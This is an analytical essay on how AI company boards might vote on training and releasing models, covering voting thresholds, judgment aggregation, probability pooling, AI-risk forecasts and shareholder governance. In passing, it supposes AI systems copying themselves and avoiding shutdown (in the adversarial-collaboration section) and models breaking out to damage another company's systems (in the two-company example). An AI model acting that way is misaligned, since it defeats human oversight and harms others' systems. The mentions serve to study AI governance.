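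If the charter requires five votes from a board of seven to override the default, a director's absence has the same effect as a vote for the default. Some charters also set a quorum, the number of members who must attend for a vote to count. *Legitimacy of collective decisions* (Kirneva and Nuñez, 2023) discusses "quorum-busting", in which a minority stays away so that the vote fails. If training continues by default and the quorum is five, three of the seven directors can prevent a vote to stop it by missing the meeting.

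Once a project is under way, people can disagree about what the default is. Suppose five directors approve a training run in January, and two of them change their minds by March. Directors who want to continue can say the run is the status quo and stopping it takes five votes, while those who want to stop can say the run needs the support of five directors and now has only three. OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements in the autumn of 2026 allowed the same disagreement.

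A charter can prevent this dispute by making every approval expire on a fixed date or after the run has used a set amount of computing power. Continuing then requires a new vote, and money already spent doesn't change the default. But repeated votes make the rule much stricter. If directors saw entirely fresh evidence each time, a safe project would pass four successive five-vote tests only 18% of the time. The effect would be smaller in practice because much of the evidence would carry over. Still, a company that adds checkpoints may need a lower threshold at each one.

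The default should be whichever course does less damage if the board wrongly leaves it in place. That isn't always stopping, since switching off a model that hospitals rely on or blocking an urgent security repair could do immediate harm.

### The cost of deciding and the cost of losing

So far the directors have wanted the same thing. When their interests conflict, the threshold also determines how often some of them must accept a decision they oppose. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described a trade-off between external costs and decision costs. External costs are the losses that a group's decisions impose on members who voted against them. They fall as the threshold rises and reach zero at unanimity, because anyone who expects to lose can block the decision. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to assemble enough votes. They rise with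 the threshold, steeply near unanimity, because every member can hold out for a better deal. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs.

Buchanan and Tullock's approach doesn't treat a simple majority as special. It suggests a high threshold where a decision could badly hurt those outvoted and a low one where delay is harmful. But requiring unanimity on a board of seven eliminates external costs only for the seven directors, not for outsiders.

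Douglas Rae made a case for simple majority in 1969, and Michael Taylor proved it formally the same year. They asked which rule gives a typical voter the lowest chance of losing, either by supporting a proposal that fails or by opposing one that passes. If each of seven directors is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, each director's chance of losing is 34% with a threshold of four votes, 38% with five, 45% with six and 49% with seven. The chance rises because whenever a supermajority rule blocks a proposal that most voters support, more voters lose than win.

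This argument counts every disappointment equally. A supporter whose proposal fails can often bring it back next month, while an opponent of a release may have no way to undo it, especially if the company has published the model's weights. If losing as an opponent is R times as bad as losing as a supporter, total harm is lowest when a proposal needs more than R/(R + 1) of the votes. When R = 3, the threshold is three quarters, which means six votes on a board of seven. Unlike the threshold for finding out whether a project is safe, this one doesn't fall towards one half in a large group. In a vote among thousands of people, protecting the losers is therefore a better reason for a supermajority than accuracy, which a bare majority could already provide if the voters were independent.

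If the board can vote again later, R also rises in a vote about safety, because wrongly blocking a project then costs less. Suppose a disaster would cost $20 billion. If refusing a safe project loses $2 billion for good, R is 10 and five votes are enough. If refusing it only causes a three-month delay that costs $200 million, R is 100 and the board needs all seven votes.

But repeated attempts also give a dangerous project more chances to be approved. With a five-vote rule and independent judgments each quarter, it would have an 11% chance of approval within a year, compared with 2.9% in a single vote. A board can limit this by refusing to vote again without new evidence, and by treating earlier votes against the project as part of the evidence.

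Delay can also cause permanent losses. People who die while waiting for a cure can't benefit from a later release, and a company that pauses may never regain its lead over a less careful rival. Irreversibility therefore supports requiring a supermajority for approval only if the permanent losses from going ahead are likely to be larger than those from waiting.

### Different thresholds for reversible and irreversible decisions

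A company can set different voting thresholds for different decisions. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how the US government might run a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. A civilian board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, would decide lower-risk, reversible questions by simple majority, such as whether to approve a new way of testing models or change what staff must report. The board would need a supermajority for more consequential and potentially irreversible decisions, including using a newly trained model inside the project and resuming training after a pause.

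The board would also vote by supermajority at checkpoints, such as before and after the first stage of training, before internal use, and before giving the model access to more systems or data. At each one, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe in a particular setting. If the team couldn't make the case, the project would stop there. This requirement fits the result that votes alone can't justify a project when R is very large. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

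Stopping a training run would be far easier than starting one. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run at once, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. This makes sense if a short halt does little harm and the person who first notices a fault has no time to persuade a board. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that someone could use this power for sabotage, and suggests limiting the damage by requiring senior approval for pauses longer than an hour.

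The proposal doesn't specify how large the supermajority should be, and its default is somewhat unclear. In the first hours of a pause, training resumes by default, and staff need increasingly senior approval to keep it stopped. Once the matter reaches the board, training stays paused unless a supermajority votes to resume it. A charter based on this proposal would need to specify exactly when the default changes, because a divided board would get opposite results before and after that moment.

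Sorting decisions by reversibility is also hard. A board can restore a reporting requirement a month after dropping it, but it may have approved a model without the report in the meantime. A simple majority could thus weaken the evidence that a later supermajority relies on. A safer rule would let a simple majority add tests and reports but require a supermajority to remove them.

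## Combining probability estimates before counting votes

A yes-or-no vote records little of what directors believe, and even a correct count can misrepresent their views. Suppose three directors, Ana, Ben and Cora, must judge two claims about a model: that it cannot cause a catastrophe unaided, and that its safeguards will prevent anyone from using it to cause one. All three agree that the company should release the model only if both claims are true.

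| Director | Cannot cause a catastrophe unaided | Safeguards will hold | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cora | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three accept each claim, but two of the three reject the release. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox because they first noticed it in courts with several judges. Most of the judges may find that a contract was valid, and most may find that the defendant broke it, while a different majority finds the defendant not liable.

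List and Pettit (2002) give a more extreme example in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will give it up only if the danger is serious, the guard works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee doubts a different condition, so each condition passes by two votes to one, yet all three employees vote against buying the guard.

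### Voting on the claims or on the release

The company releases the model if Ana, Ben and Cora vote on the claims, but not if they vote on the release itself. *The Condorcet set* (Nehring, Pivato and Puppe, 2011) shows that when majority judgments conflict like this, the order of voting affects the result, because earlier decisions restrict later ones. Suppose the board first votes against release and then accepts that the model is harmless unaided. To be consistent, it must record that the safeguards will fail, although two of the three directors think they will hold. This could easily happen if a company settled the three questions at meetings months apart.

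Suppose each director judges each claim correctly 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent. The table gives the chance of release under each procedure.

| | Voting on the claims | Voting on the release |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims are true | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| One claim is false | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Both claims are false | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Voting on the release is more cautious because a single doubt, even a mistaken one, is enough for a director to vote no. If the two cases in the top rows are equally likely and the third never happens, voting on the release does less harm whenever a dangerous release is more than about 2.3 times as bad as blocking a safe one.

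Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, use Condorcet's jury theorem to compare voting on the claims with voting on the conclusion. They find that voting on the claims is always better if the group wants to be right for the right reasons. If it only wants to be right, voting on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable. De Clippel and Eliaz treat the vote as a game among people with a common interest, and find that voting on the claims uses their information better in a group of any size. The advantage is usually tiny in large groups, but may be larger in a small group such as a board.

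### Why no counting rule removes the paradox

List and Pettit proved that the paradox isn't peculiar to majority voting. They looked for a rule that turns individual judgments on two claims, on "both are true" and on "they are not both true" into judgments for the group. They imposed three conditions:

- The rule works for every combination of judgments, as long as each person's own judgments are logical.
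- It treats all the people alike.
- It treats all the statements alike, so two statements with the same supporters get the same answer.

The group's judgments must also be consistent, include everything that follows from them, and be complete, meaning that the group accepts each statement or its negation. No rule can meet all these conditions.

The table of Ana, Ben and Cora's judgments proves the result for three people. "The model cannot cause a catastrophe unaided", "the safeguards will hold" and "these are not both true" have two supporters each, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the rule rejects all three, it rejects "these are not both true", so completeness requires it to accept that both claims are true. It must then accept the first claim, which it has rejected.

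A board can avoid the paradox by giving up one of the conditions. It could vote only on the claims, which treats them differently from the conclusion, or let the chair decide whenever the paradox arises, which treats directors unequally. If the directors happen to line up from most to least trusting, with the supporters of each statement all at one end, majority voting gives the judgments of the director in the middle.

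Another way to keep the board from contradicting itself is to require more than (k − 1)/k of the votes for each judgment, where k is the number of linked questions. The two claims and the release make three questions, so each judgment needs five of the seven votes. This works for the same reason that a five-vote rule prevents cycles among three options. But the board may fail to reach a judgment. Five directors could accept one claim and five the other, with only three accepting both. If the charter lets the board infer a release from the claims it has accepted, the company would release a model that four of its seven directors want to hold.

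None of these rules records how confident the directors are. A director who is 95% sure of each claim, and considers the two claims independent, will vote yes to both while believing there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one is false.

### Unanimous votes for opposite reasons

A unanimous vote can hide a deep disagreement. Suppose Lena and Karl are voting on whether to release a model that might lead to rapid automation of office work (event E). Both assign a value of 0 to holding the model back. Lena wants automation and gives E a probability of 0.9. She values the release at +1 if E happens and −5 if it doesn't, since the company would have given up its lead for nothing. Karl wants office work to stay much as it is. He gives E a probability of 0.1 and values the release at −5 if E happens and +1 if it doesn't.

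Lena and Karl each expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4 from the release, so they both vote yes. But if we average their beliefs and their values, E has a probability of 0.5 and the release is worth −2. It would be worth −2 at any probability, because one of them will gain 1 and the other will lose 5 whether or not E happens.

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people support the same plan for opposite reasons. In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to its rich neighbour. Some hate the traditional way of life and expect the bridge to end it, while the rest love that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without disturbing it. Mongin thinks their agreement gives an international organisation no reason to build the bridge. If two people disagree about probabilities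 and rank two outcomes in opposite orders, there are infinitely many plans they would both support for opposite reasons.

Under the Pareto principle, society should prefer whatever all its members prefer. Mongin objects that a preference is only as good as the reasons behind it, and here the reasons conflict. That doesn't make the opposite choice right, since an observer who knows only these reasons can't decide between them. The figure of −2 depends on a further assumption, which Mongin doesn't make, that a unit of value means the same to Lena as to Karl.

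A charter can still reasonably make Lena and Karl's vote binding. Most people see no reason to stop two adults from betting their own money on opposite beliefs, and Mongin accepts that citizens can legitimately decide something together for different reasons. But the vote is poor evidence that the release is a good idea, and outsiders who would bear the consequences have little reason to defer to it.

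Lena and Karl both support the release, but they wouldn't if they shared an estimate of E's probability. Lena supports it only if the probability is above 5/6, and Karl only if it is below 1/6. Any shared estimate would lead at least one of them to oppose the release, and an estimate between 1/6 and 5/6 would lead both to oppose it.

A group can't solve the problem by combining beliefs and values into one rational set of preferences that respects every unanimous choice. According to a theorem Mongin describes, any method that does this must, under fairly mild conditions, copy one member's probabilities or one member's values. Under a slightly stronger version of the Pareto principle, no such method exists. A board that averages its members' probabilities must therefore be willing to overrule some unanimous preferences.

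### Two ways to average a small risk

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of people's probabilities. Logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling, raises each person's probability for an outcome to the power of that person's weight, multiplies the results together, and then rescales these products to add up to one across all possible outcomes. The weights add up to one in both methods. For a single yes-or-no question with equal weights, logarithmic pooling is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds.

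Suppose six of the seven directors put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and the seventh puts it at 20%. The linear average is (6 × 0.1% + 20%)/7 = 2.9%. For the logarithmic pool, we multiply six odds of about 0.001 by one of 0.25 and take the seventh root, which gives odds of 0.0022 and a probability of 0.22%, lower by a factor of 13. Ines, who would accept a risk of up to 1%, would hold back the model if she used the linear average but release it if she used the logarithmic pool.

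The highest estimate dominates the linear average. If the worried director goes from 20% to 40%, the linear average doubles to 5.8%, while the logarithmic pool rises only from 0.22% to 0.25%. Very low estimates affect the logarithmic pool much more. If one of the other six directors says one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the linear average barely moves, but the logarithmic pool falls to 0.03%. A single estimate of zero would reduce the pool to zero, however worried the other directors were. Logarithmic pooling is therefore dangerous for a board with even one director who is determined to release.

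### What each method preserves

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) compares these methods by their properties. Linear pooling has two attractive properties. The group's probability for an event depends only on its members' probabilities for that event, and if all members have identical opinions, the group adopts them. When there are more than two possible outcomes, no other method has both properties.

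Without the first property, the result can depend on how somebody divides up the possibilities. Suppose two directors both put the chance of catastrophe at 2%. One divides it into 1.9% for a cyberattack and 0.1% for a pandemic, and the other does the reverse. If they report only the total, the logarithmic pool is 2%. If they report the two kinds separately, the pooled probabilities add up to 0.9%, although neither director thinks the risk is that low.

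Logarithmic pooling handles new evidence better than linear averaging. Suppose a test gives a warning that is ten times as likely if the model will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. If the seven directors each revise their estimates and then take the linear average, they get 11%. If they average first and then revise the result, they get 23%. With linear averaging, anyone who controls when the board sees the test can therefore change the board's estimate. Logarithmic pooling gives 2.2% in either order.

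Both methods can give badly wrong estimates when directors have different evidence. Suppose all seven start at 1%, and each then studies something the others haven't seen and arrives at 2%. Either method gives an average of 2%, but each director has found evidence that roughly doubles the odds of catastrophe. If these findings are independent, together they multiply the odds by about 137, which raises the probability from 1% to 58%. Multiplicative pooling, which Dietrich and List recommend for private information, can produce this result if the shared starting estimate is counted only once. If the directors had all read the same report, the combined estimate should be 2%.

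| Property | Linear | Logarithmic | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event's pooled probability depends only on members' probabilities for that event | Yes | No | No |
| The group adopts its members' opinions if they are all identical | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shared evidence has the same effect before or after pooling | No | Yes | No |
| One member's private evidence has the same effect before or after pooling | No | No | Yes |
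| Events that every member considers unrelated stay unrelated | No | No | No |

The last row matters for the two claims about the model. Suppose one director gives them probabilities of 90% and 50%, another gives them 50% and 90%, and both think the claims are unrelated. Each director then puts the chance that both are true at 45%, so the linear average is also 45%. But the average for each claim is 70%, and two unrelated claims with that probability would both be true 49% of the time. Pooling the basic claims first and deriving the rest from them, as Dietrich and List (2014) suggest in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, would give 49% and is the probabilistic version of voting on the claims.

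Sometimes no average of the estimates is useful. Suppose a catastrophe requires two unrelated flaws, each with a 1% chance of existing. One director finds the first flaw and another finds the second, but they don't tell each other. Both now put the risk at 1%, so any average is 1%, even though the model has both flaws. If they compared estimates, each would see that the other's had risen from 0.01% to 1% and could work out what the other had found. Mongin makes a similar argument with two people who privately draw balls from an urn. That problem also disappears once they hear each other's estimates and revise their own.

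### How far people disagree about catastrophic AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 of AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Experts and superforecasters gave much higher probabilities than the public, with medians of 62% and 70% compared with 35%.

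The survey also covered a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts' median estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves.

| Progress by 2030 | Risk by 2030 | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two directors could accept every number in this table and still differ fivefold about the risk this century, because they expect different rates of progress. Forecasters have underestimated AI progress before, which suggests caution about the slow scenario. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that in an earlier tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7% to AI advances that then happened, while experts gave them 24.6%.

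Medians also hide how much experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts across all questions came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The wording of a question can matter more than any of this. When the institute asked the public about the risk of human extinction, the median answer was 5% with one phrasing and 1 in 15 million with another. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, someone who worked on the tournament thought the effect was probably smaller for experts and superforecasters, but said there had been very little research on forecasting low probabilities. Directors usually aren't experts or superforecasters, so a board should test the wording of its questions before relying on the answers.

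### What eight weeks of discussion changed

People might disagree only because they haven't heard each other's arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, tested this in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, talked online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

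The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

Evidence due by 2030 may not do much to narrow the gap between sceptics and people concerned about AI. One of the best questions identified was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI had abilities like copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group expected a more intelligent species to displace a less intelligent one, as humans have displaced other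 species.

Much of the dispute was about timing, since the two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought AI would very probably outperform humans at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave a 40% chance.

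The researchers chose these participants because they disagreed strongly, so ordinary directors might change their views more. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents on scientific disputes. About 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

Pooling the two groups' final medians with equal weights gives 10% by the linear method and 1.7% by the logarithmic one. Eight weeks of discussion had lowered these figures from 12.6% and 1.8%, so the choice of method affected the pooled estimate far more than the discussion did.

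### How a board could use its estimates

A board should ask for estimates and reasons before it averages anything. If two directors have seen different evidence, they should share it and estimate again. If they have the same evidence and still disagree, an average is more defensible. If one of the seven directors has the right estimate, and each is equally likely to be that person, the linear average is the actual chance of catastrophe. For a risk that the company can't undo, this is a good reason to prefer the linear average to the logarithmic pool, which can almost erase one well-founded warning.

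The board should also keep the individual estimates. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability can mislead when people know little about how something works. It gives the example of a die with a star on one face and possibly on three others, so the chance of rolling a star is somewhere between 1/6 and 4/6. If every estimate is below the directors' limits, the board can release the model without choosing how to average them. If the estimates fall on both sides of those limits, more testing may be more useful than a better formula for combining them.

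Pooling can reverse a decision even when the directors' estimates are fairly close. Ruth and Ines put the risk at 2% and Omar at 10%. Ruth and Omar would accept a risk of up to 5%, and Ines only 1%. If they vote on their own estimates, they hold the model by two votes to one. Their linear average is 4.7%, and if all three vote on that figure, Ruth and Omar release the model over Ines's objection. If Omar had said 12%, the linear average would be 5.3% and all three would vote to hold. But the logarithmic pool would be 3.7%, and Ruth and Omar would again outvote Ines to release the model. A board therefore needs to choose its method before any director writes down an estimate.

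## Choosing who votes and with what weight

The seven directors have had one vote each so far, but the votes could go to the company's owners or to everyone its models affect. Shareholder voting gives each share one vote, while stakeholder voting gives each affected person one vote, whatever shares they hold. Companies have used other weights too. Alan Miller (2021) notes that in the early nineteenth century shareholders often had one vote each however many shares they owned, while many companies today give their founders extra votes.

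### Two companies that can harm each other

Crès and Tvede (2013), in *Production externalities*, compare the two rules in an example with two companies. Suppose both are AI developers, and each tests models that could break out and damage the other's systems. Let a₁ and a₂ be the precautions they take, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Their profits, in billions of dollars, are

Company 1: 1 − a₁ + 2a₂

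Company 2: 1 − a₂ + 2a₁

Maya owns all of Company 1 and Tomas owns all of Company 2. Full precaution costs the company that takes it $1 billion and saves the other company $2 billion.

| Precautions | Maya earns | Tomas earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company takes any | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only Company 1, in full | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Only Company 2, in full | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both, in full | 2 | 2 | 4 |

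Under shareholder voting, Maya alone decides what Company 1 does. Precautions there only cost her money, so she chooses none. Tomas does the same, and each earns $1 billion when each could have earned $2 billion. If they could vote on a package for both companies, they would both vote for full precautions, but Maya could then use her votes in Company 1 to drop its precautions and earn $3 billion. With packages allowed, shareholder voting has no stable outcome in this example.

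If Maya and Tomas instead have one vote each in both companies, and any change needs more than half of the votes, Maya can no longer drop Company 1's precautions without Tomas's consent. Full precautions by both companies are then stable. But every other combination of precautions is stable too, because more precaution at Company 1 costs Maya money and less costs Tomas money, so one of them blocks every change. If the companies start with no precautions, they keep none, and the owners are no better off than under shareholder voting.

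Packages help here because, starting from no precautions, both owners would vote for full precautions at both companies, and neither could back out alone. The stable outcomes are those in which at least one company takes full precautions. These include the second row of the table, where Maya earns nothing and the total is $1 billion below its maximum. Tomas has no reason to vote for a change that would cost him $1 billion. Stakeholder voting makes a good outcome possible in this example, but the result depends on the default and on who can propose a package.

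### When voters count the harm to other companies

Most investors own parts of several companies. If Maya owned 60% of Company 1 and 40% of Company 2, full precautions at Company 1 would cost her $0.6 billion and earn her $0.8 billion, so she would vote for them even under shareholder voting. Crès and Tvede show that, in general, a company whose plan survives a vote behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of all the companies' profits, with weights that depend on what the voters own.

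A company that gives every company's profit the same weight treats a dollar of damage to another company like a dollar of its own costs, which economists call perfect internalisation. Crès and Tvede prove that this can be a stable outcome if, for every coalition large enough to win a vote, some mix of its members' portfolios contains the same fraction of every company. Maya and Tomas meet this condition together, but under shareholder voting Maya alone can win a vote in Company 1. She owns none of Company 2, so the condition fails.

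Shareholders who hold most of a company's votes tend to own more of it than of other companies, so they give too much weight to its profit. Under stakeholder voting, the same coalitions can win in every company, and the average person's portfolio contains the same fraction of each company. If people's portfolios are spread symmetrically around that average, perfect internalisation is stable even with a simple majority. Caplin and Nalebuff's theorem suggests that a 64% majority would be enough for a wider range of distributions.

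Without such a pattern, the threshold has to be higher to guarantee a stable outcome. If each of n companies can vary its plan in q ways, the threshold must be at least the smaller of q/(q + 1) and (n − 1)/n. For ten companies that each choose a pace and a safety budget, this is two thirds under either voting rule. When voters can change several companies' plans at once, stakeholder voting needs (n − 1)/n, or 90% for ten companies, and shareholder voting has no guarantee. Crès and Tvede conjecture, but have not proved, that stakeholder voting is more likely overall to internalise harm.

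A large gap in the model is that companies harm only each other's profits, so people without shares lose nothing and have no interest in voting. Not voting for a change counts in favor of the default, so no change could pass if half of the population owned no shares. The model therefore supports giving votes to the owners of other companies, but it leaves out people harmed in other ways, such as a translator who loses work or a patient in a hospital that a cyberattack shuts down.

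In *Corporate self-regulation of imperfect competition* (Crès and Tvede, 2022), people without shares have a reason to vote because a large company's output affects the prices they pay. Customers want more output and lower prices than the main shareholders do. Stakeholder voting could push a company too far in the customers' direction, which Crès and Tvede call excessive regulation. But the average voter favours the efficient, competitive level of output under stakeholder voting, which is typically not the case under shareholder voting.

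### Why the largest shareholder usually decides

*Majority Voting and Corporate Control* (DeMarzo, 1993) showed that shareholder voting typically doesn't give small owners influence in proportion to their stakes. When markets are incomplete and shareholders decide by simple majority, a stable plan is almost always the one that the largest shareholder likes best.

A version of Plott's argument about symmetry shows why. Suppose that plans vary in two dimensions, that each shareholder prefers plans closer to their own ideal, and that one plan is stable. Suppose also that the straight line through this plan and the ideal of a shareholder called Jo contains no ideals at any other point. Tilting the line slightly around the plan puts Jo's shares on its left side, and tilting it the other way puts them on its right. In both cases, neither side can have more than half of the shares, because its members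 would then vote for a change.

Adding the two cases together shows that the shares held by the others on the left, the shares held by the others on the right and twice Jo's shares total at most 100%. But those left and right shares, Jo's shares counted once and the shares of the person whose ideal is the stable plan total exactly 100%. That person must therefore own at least as many shares as Jo. Since Jo could be any of the other shareholders, the stable plan must be the largest shareholder's ideal.

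Small owners' votes help to determine whether the largest shareholder's plan is stable, but they can't make any other plan stable, and often no plan is stable. *Corporate Control and the Stock Market* (Demichelis and Ritzberger, 2006) gives an example in which owners with 46%, 27% and 27% of the shares vote on three levels of output, and each level loses to another. In the paper's main model, which allows only two levels, voting takes a little effort, which is enough to give the dominant shareholder control.

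DeMarzo also found that when a board controls which proposals come to a vote, shareholders outside the board have no influence on the plan. This fits the almost unanimous support that shareholders of listed companies give to directors' motions. Crès and Tvede (2021), in *Democracy, the Market, and the Firm*, consider that support a striking puzzle.

A shareholder can dominate with far fewer than half of the votes. Suppose one investor owns 25% of a company and 75 others own 1% each. If each of the others is independently equally likely to vote yes or no, the large investor decides the result more than 99% of the time. Each small investor decides it about once in 700 times, so the large investor has about 700 times as much power as a small one with only 25 times as many shares.

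*Shareholder Voting Power* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports Jonathon Zytnick's calculations of this kind of voting power for US public companies. Where the largest shareholder owned 25% to 30%, their voting power was above 80% in about two thirds of companies and above 99% in nearly a third. Zytnick also argues that a shareholder with 22% and many small opponents may be far more powerful than one with 35% who faces several other large shareholders. Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, now assumes that nobody with less than a third of the votes controls a company through shares alone. These figures suggest that the cut-off is too high.

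### Owners who care about more than money

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) starts from the fact that many people care about more than their own income, unlike the voters considered so far. People buy electric cars and free-range chicken at some cost to themselves, so they may also want the companies they own to give up some profit to avoid harming others.

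Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should make money and leave good works to their owners. Hart and Zingales agree about most charitable gifts, since a shareholder can usually donate a dividend as easily as the company can donate its profit. But this doesn't work when the same act produces both the profit and the harm, and the owners can't undo the harm. A shareholder who regrets the release of a model's weights can't use the dividend to reverse it. Hart and Zingales therefore want shareholders to vote on such decisions.

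*The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) gives the example of the retailer Costco, which could stop using antibiotics in raising chickens. Suppose stopping would cost the company $120 million and save the public $180 million by slowing the spread of resistant bacteria. With three equal shareholders, each would lose $40 million. Everyone else would gain $100 million, which is the public's $180 million minus the other two shareholders' $80 million. A shareholder would therefore vote to stop if they value a dollar to others at more than 40 cents to themselves. With 100 equal shareholders, each would lose only $1.2 million and the threshold would fall to about 2 cents, so almost anyone with a conscience would vote for the option that is better overall.

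This depends on how responsible a small shareholder feels. In the 2022 model, someone who owns 1% of the company considers all the harm it does, but in the 2017 model the same person feels responsible for only 1% of that harm. Under the 2017 model, the limit is 67 cents however small the stake, so spreading the shares among more people doesn't make the outcome of the vote any less harmful. Which model is more accurate matters a great deal for a newly listed AI company with many small investors.

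In actual votes, shareholders sometimes support such causes. In 2021, 81% of DuPont's shareholders approved a proposal that the company disclose how much plastic it releases. But disclosure requires little sacrifice, and shareholder proposals of this kind aren't legally binding on US companies. A vote to give up a year's lead over a rival would be a much harder test of shareholders' support.

Owners who would vote for caution may still sell to someone who wouldn't. Suppose a careful company is worth $100 a share and would be worth $150 if it took fewer precautions. A bidder offers $120 a share and plans to buy out anyone who refuses at $110 once the takeover succeeds. Each small shareholder knows their decision won't change the result. If the bid succeeds, selling brings $120 instead of $110. If it fails, a shareholder who sold for $120 can buy the share back for $100. So everyone sells,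 even if most of them would have voted against the bidder's plan.

Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift. A bidder with a conscience can't profit in the same way, because buying a careless company at $150 and making it careful would lose $50 a share. US courts have made such two-price offers much harder, and takeover defences now effectively force a bidder to hold a vote, so the danger is smaller than it was.

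If competition has driven prices so low that a careful company would have to close, its owners may have little profit left to lose by choosing care. But if the only rival is careless and has lower costs, it could take the whole market and do more harm than the careful company would have. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to cause harm that somebody else would otherwise cause. Shareholders of an AI developer in a close race would face the same question.

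### Investors who own a little of everything

Even selfish investors may want a company to avoid harming other companies if they own shares in those too. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, so its investors gain little when one company profits at another's expense. Condon (2021) argues in *Externalities and the Common Owner* that diversified investors should rationally want each company to take account of the harm it does to the rest of their portfolio, and that this can explain why large investors have pressed fossil fuel producers to cut emissions.

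The argument has become more relevant as ownership has spread. According to research that Crès and Tvede cite, shareholders of large US companies would have wanted those companies to give other companies' profits a weight of about 0.2 in the early 1980s and 0.7 in the late 2010s. A weight of one would mean that a company valued other companies' profits as much as its own.

Diversification gives investors a financial reason to consider only harm to companies in their portfolios. In the earlier example, a release earns its owners $2 billion and costs everyone else $3 billion. If $2.5 billion of the harm falls on listed companies, an investor who owns the same fraction of every company will oppose the release. If listed companies bear only $1 billion and the rest falls on workers, patients and small businesses, the same investor gains and votes for it. People without shares have no vote, and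 their losses don't lower the value of anyone's portfolio.

Foreign owners may have even less reason for caution. Someone who lives abroad and owns shares in an AI company receives the profit but may not bear the lost jobs or higher taxes in the company's home country. Likewise, a fund that holds only American shares doesn't count damage to companies elsewhere. Future people can't own shares or vote today, and share prices reflect some harm to future profits but not harm to those people.

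Owners can also sell before the harm arrives. An investor who expects a release to raise the share price for two years and cause a disaster in the third can vote for it and sell in time, at least if buyers are less well informed. *Trading and Shareholder Voting*, summarised on the website of ECGI, a corporate governance institute, questions the comparison between companies and political democracies because shareholders can trade their shares.

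In *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, Tallarita (2023) expects diversified owners to do little about climate change, for three reasons. Most of the world's companies are private or have a controlling shareholder, so index funds have little say in them. The funds bear only a fraction of the social cost of emissions, so they have weak incentives to act. A single manager also runs dozens of funds with conflicting interests. The first reason applies to an AI developer while it is private, and after it goes public if a shareholder keeps control. The second is stronger for extinction, because the loss of a portfolio would be a negligible part of the harm.

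Common owners might also encourage companies to compete less. One study that Hart and Zingales discuss found that common ownership raised US airline fares by 3% to 7%, though later work disputes this. An investor in several AI developers might vote for a joint slowdown because it reduces the risk of an accident or because it lets all the developers charge more, and others couldn't tell which from the vote alone.

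### The case against a wider electorate

If shareholders overlook so many people, a natural remedy is to give those people votes. One drawback is that the voters would then have less in common. Shareholders disagree about many things, but nearly all of them want more profit, and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann considers this similarity an advantage of giving them the votes. Staff, customers and neighbours have no common aim like this, so a vote among them is more likely to have several dimensions and need a high threshold.

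A wider electorate may also know less, though Condorcet's jury theorem implies that its size can partly make up for this. If voters judge independently and 101 members of the public each have a 55% chance of judging a model correctly, their majority is right about 84% of the time, nearly as often as the majority of seven directors who are each right 70% of the time. But people who follow the same news are unlikely to judge independently, and a person with one vote among millions has little reason to study a safety report.

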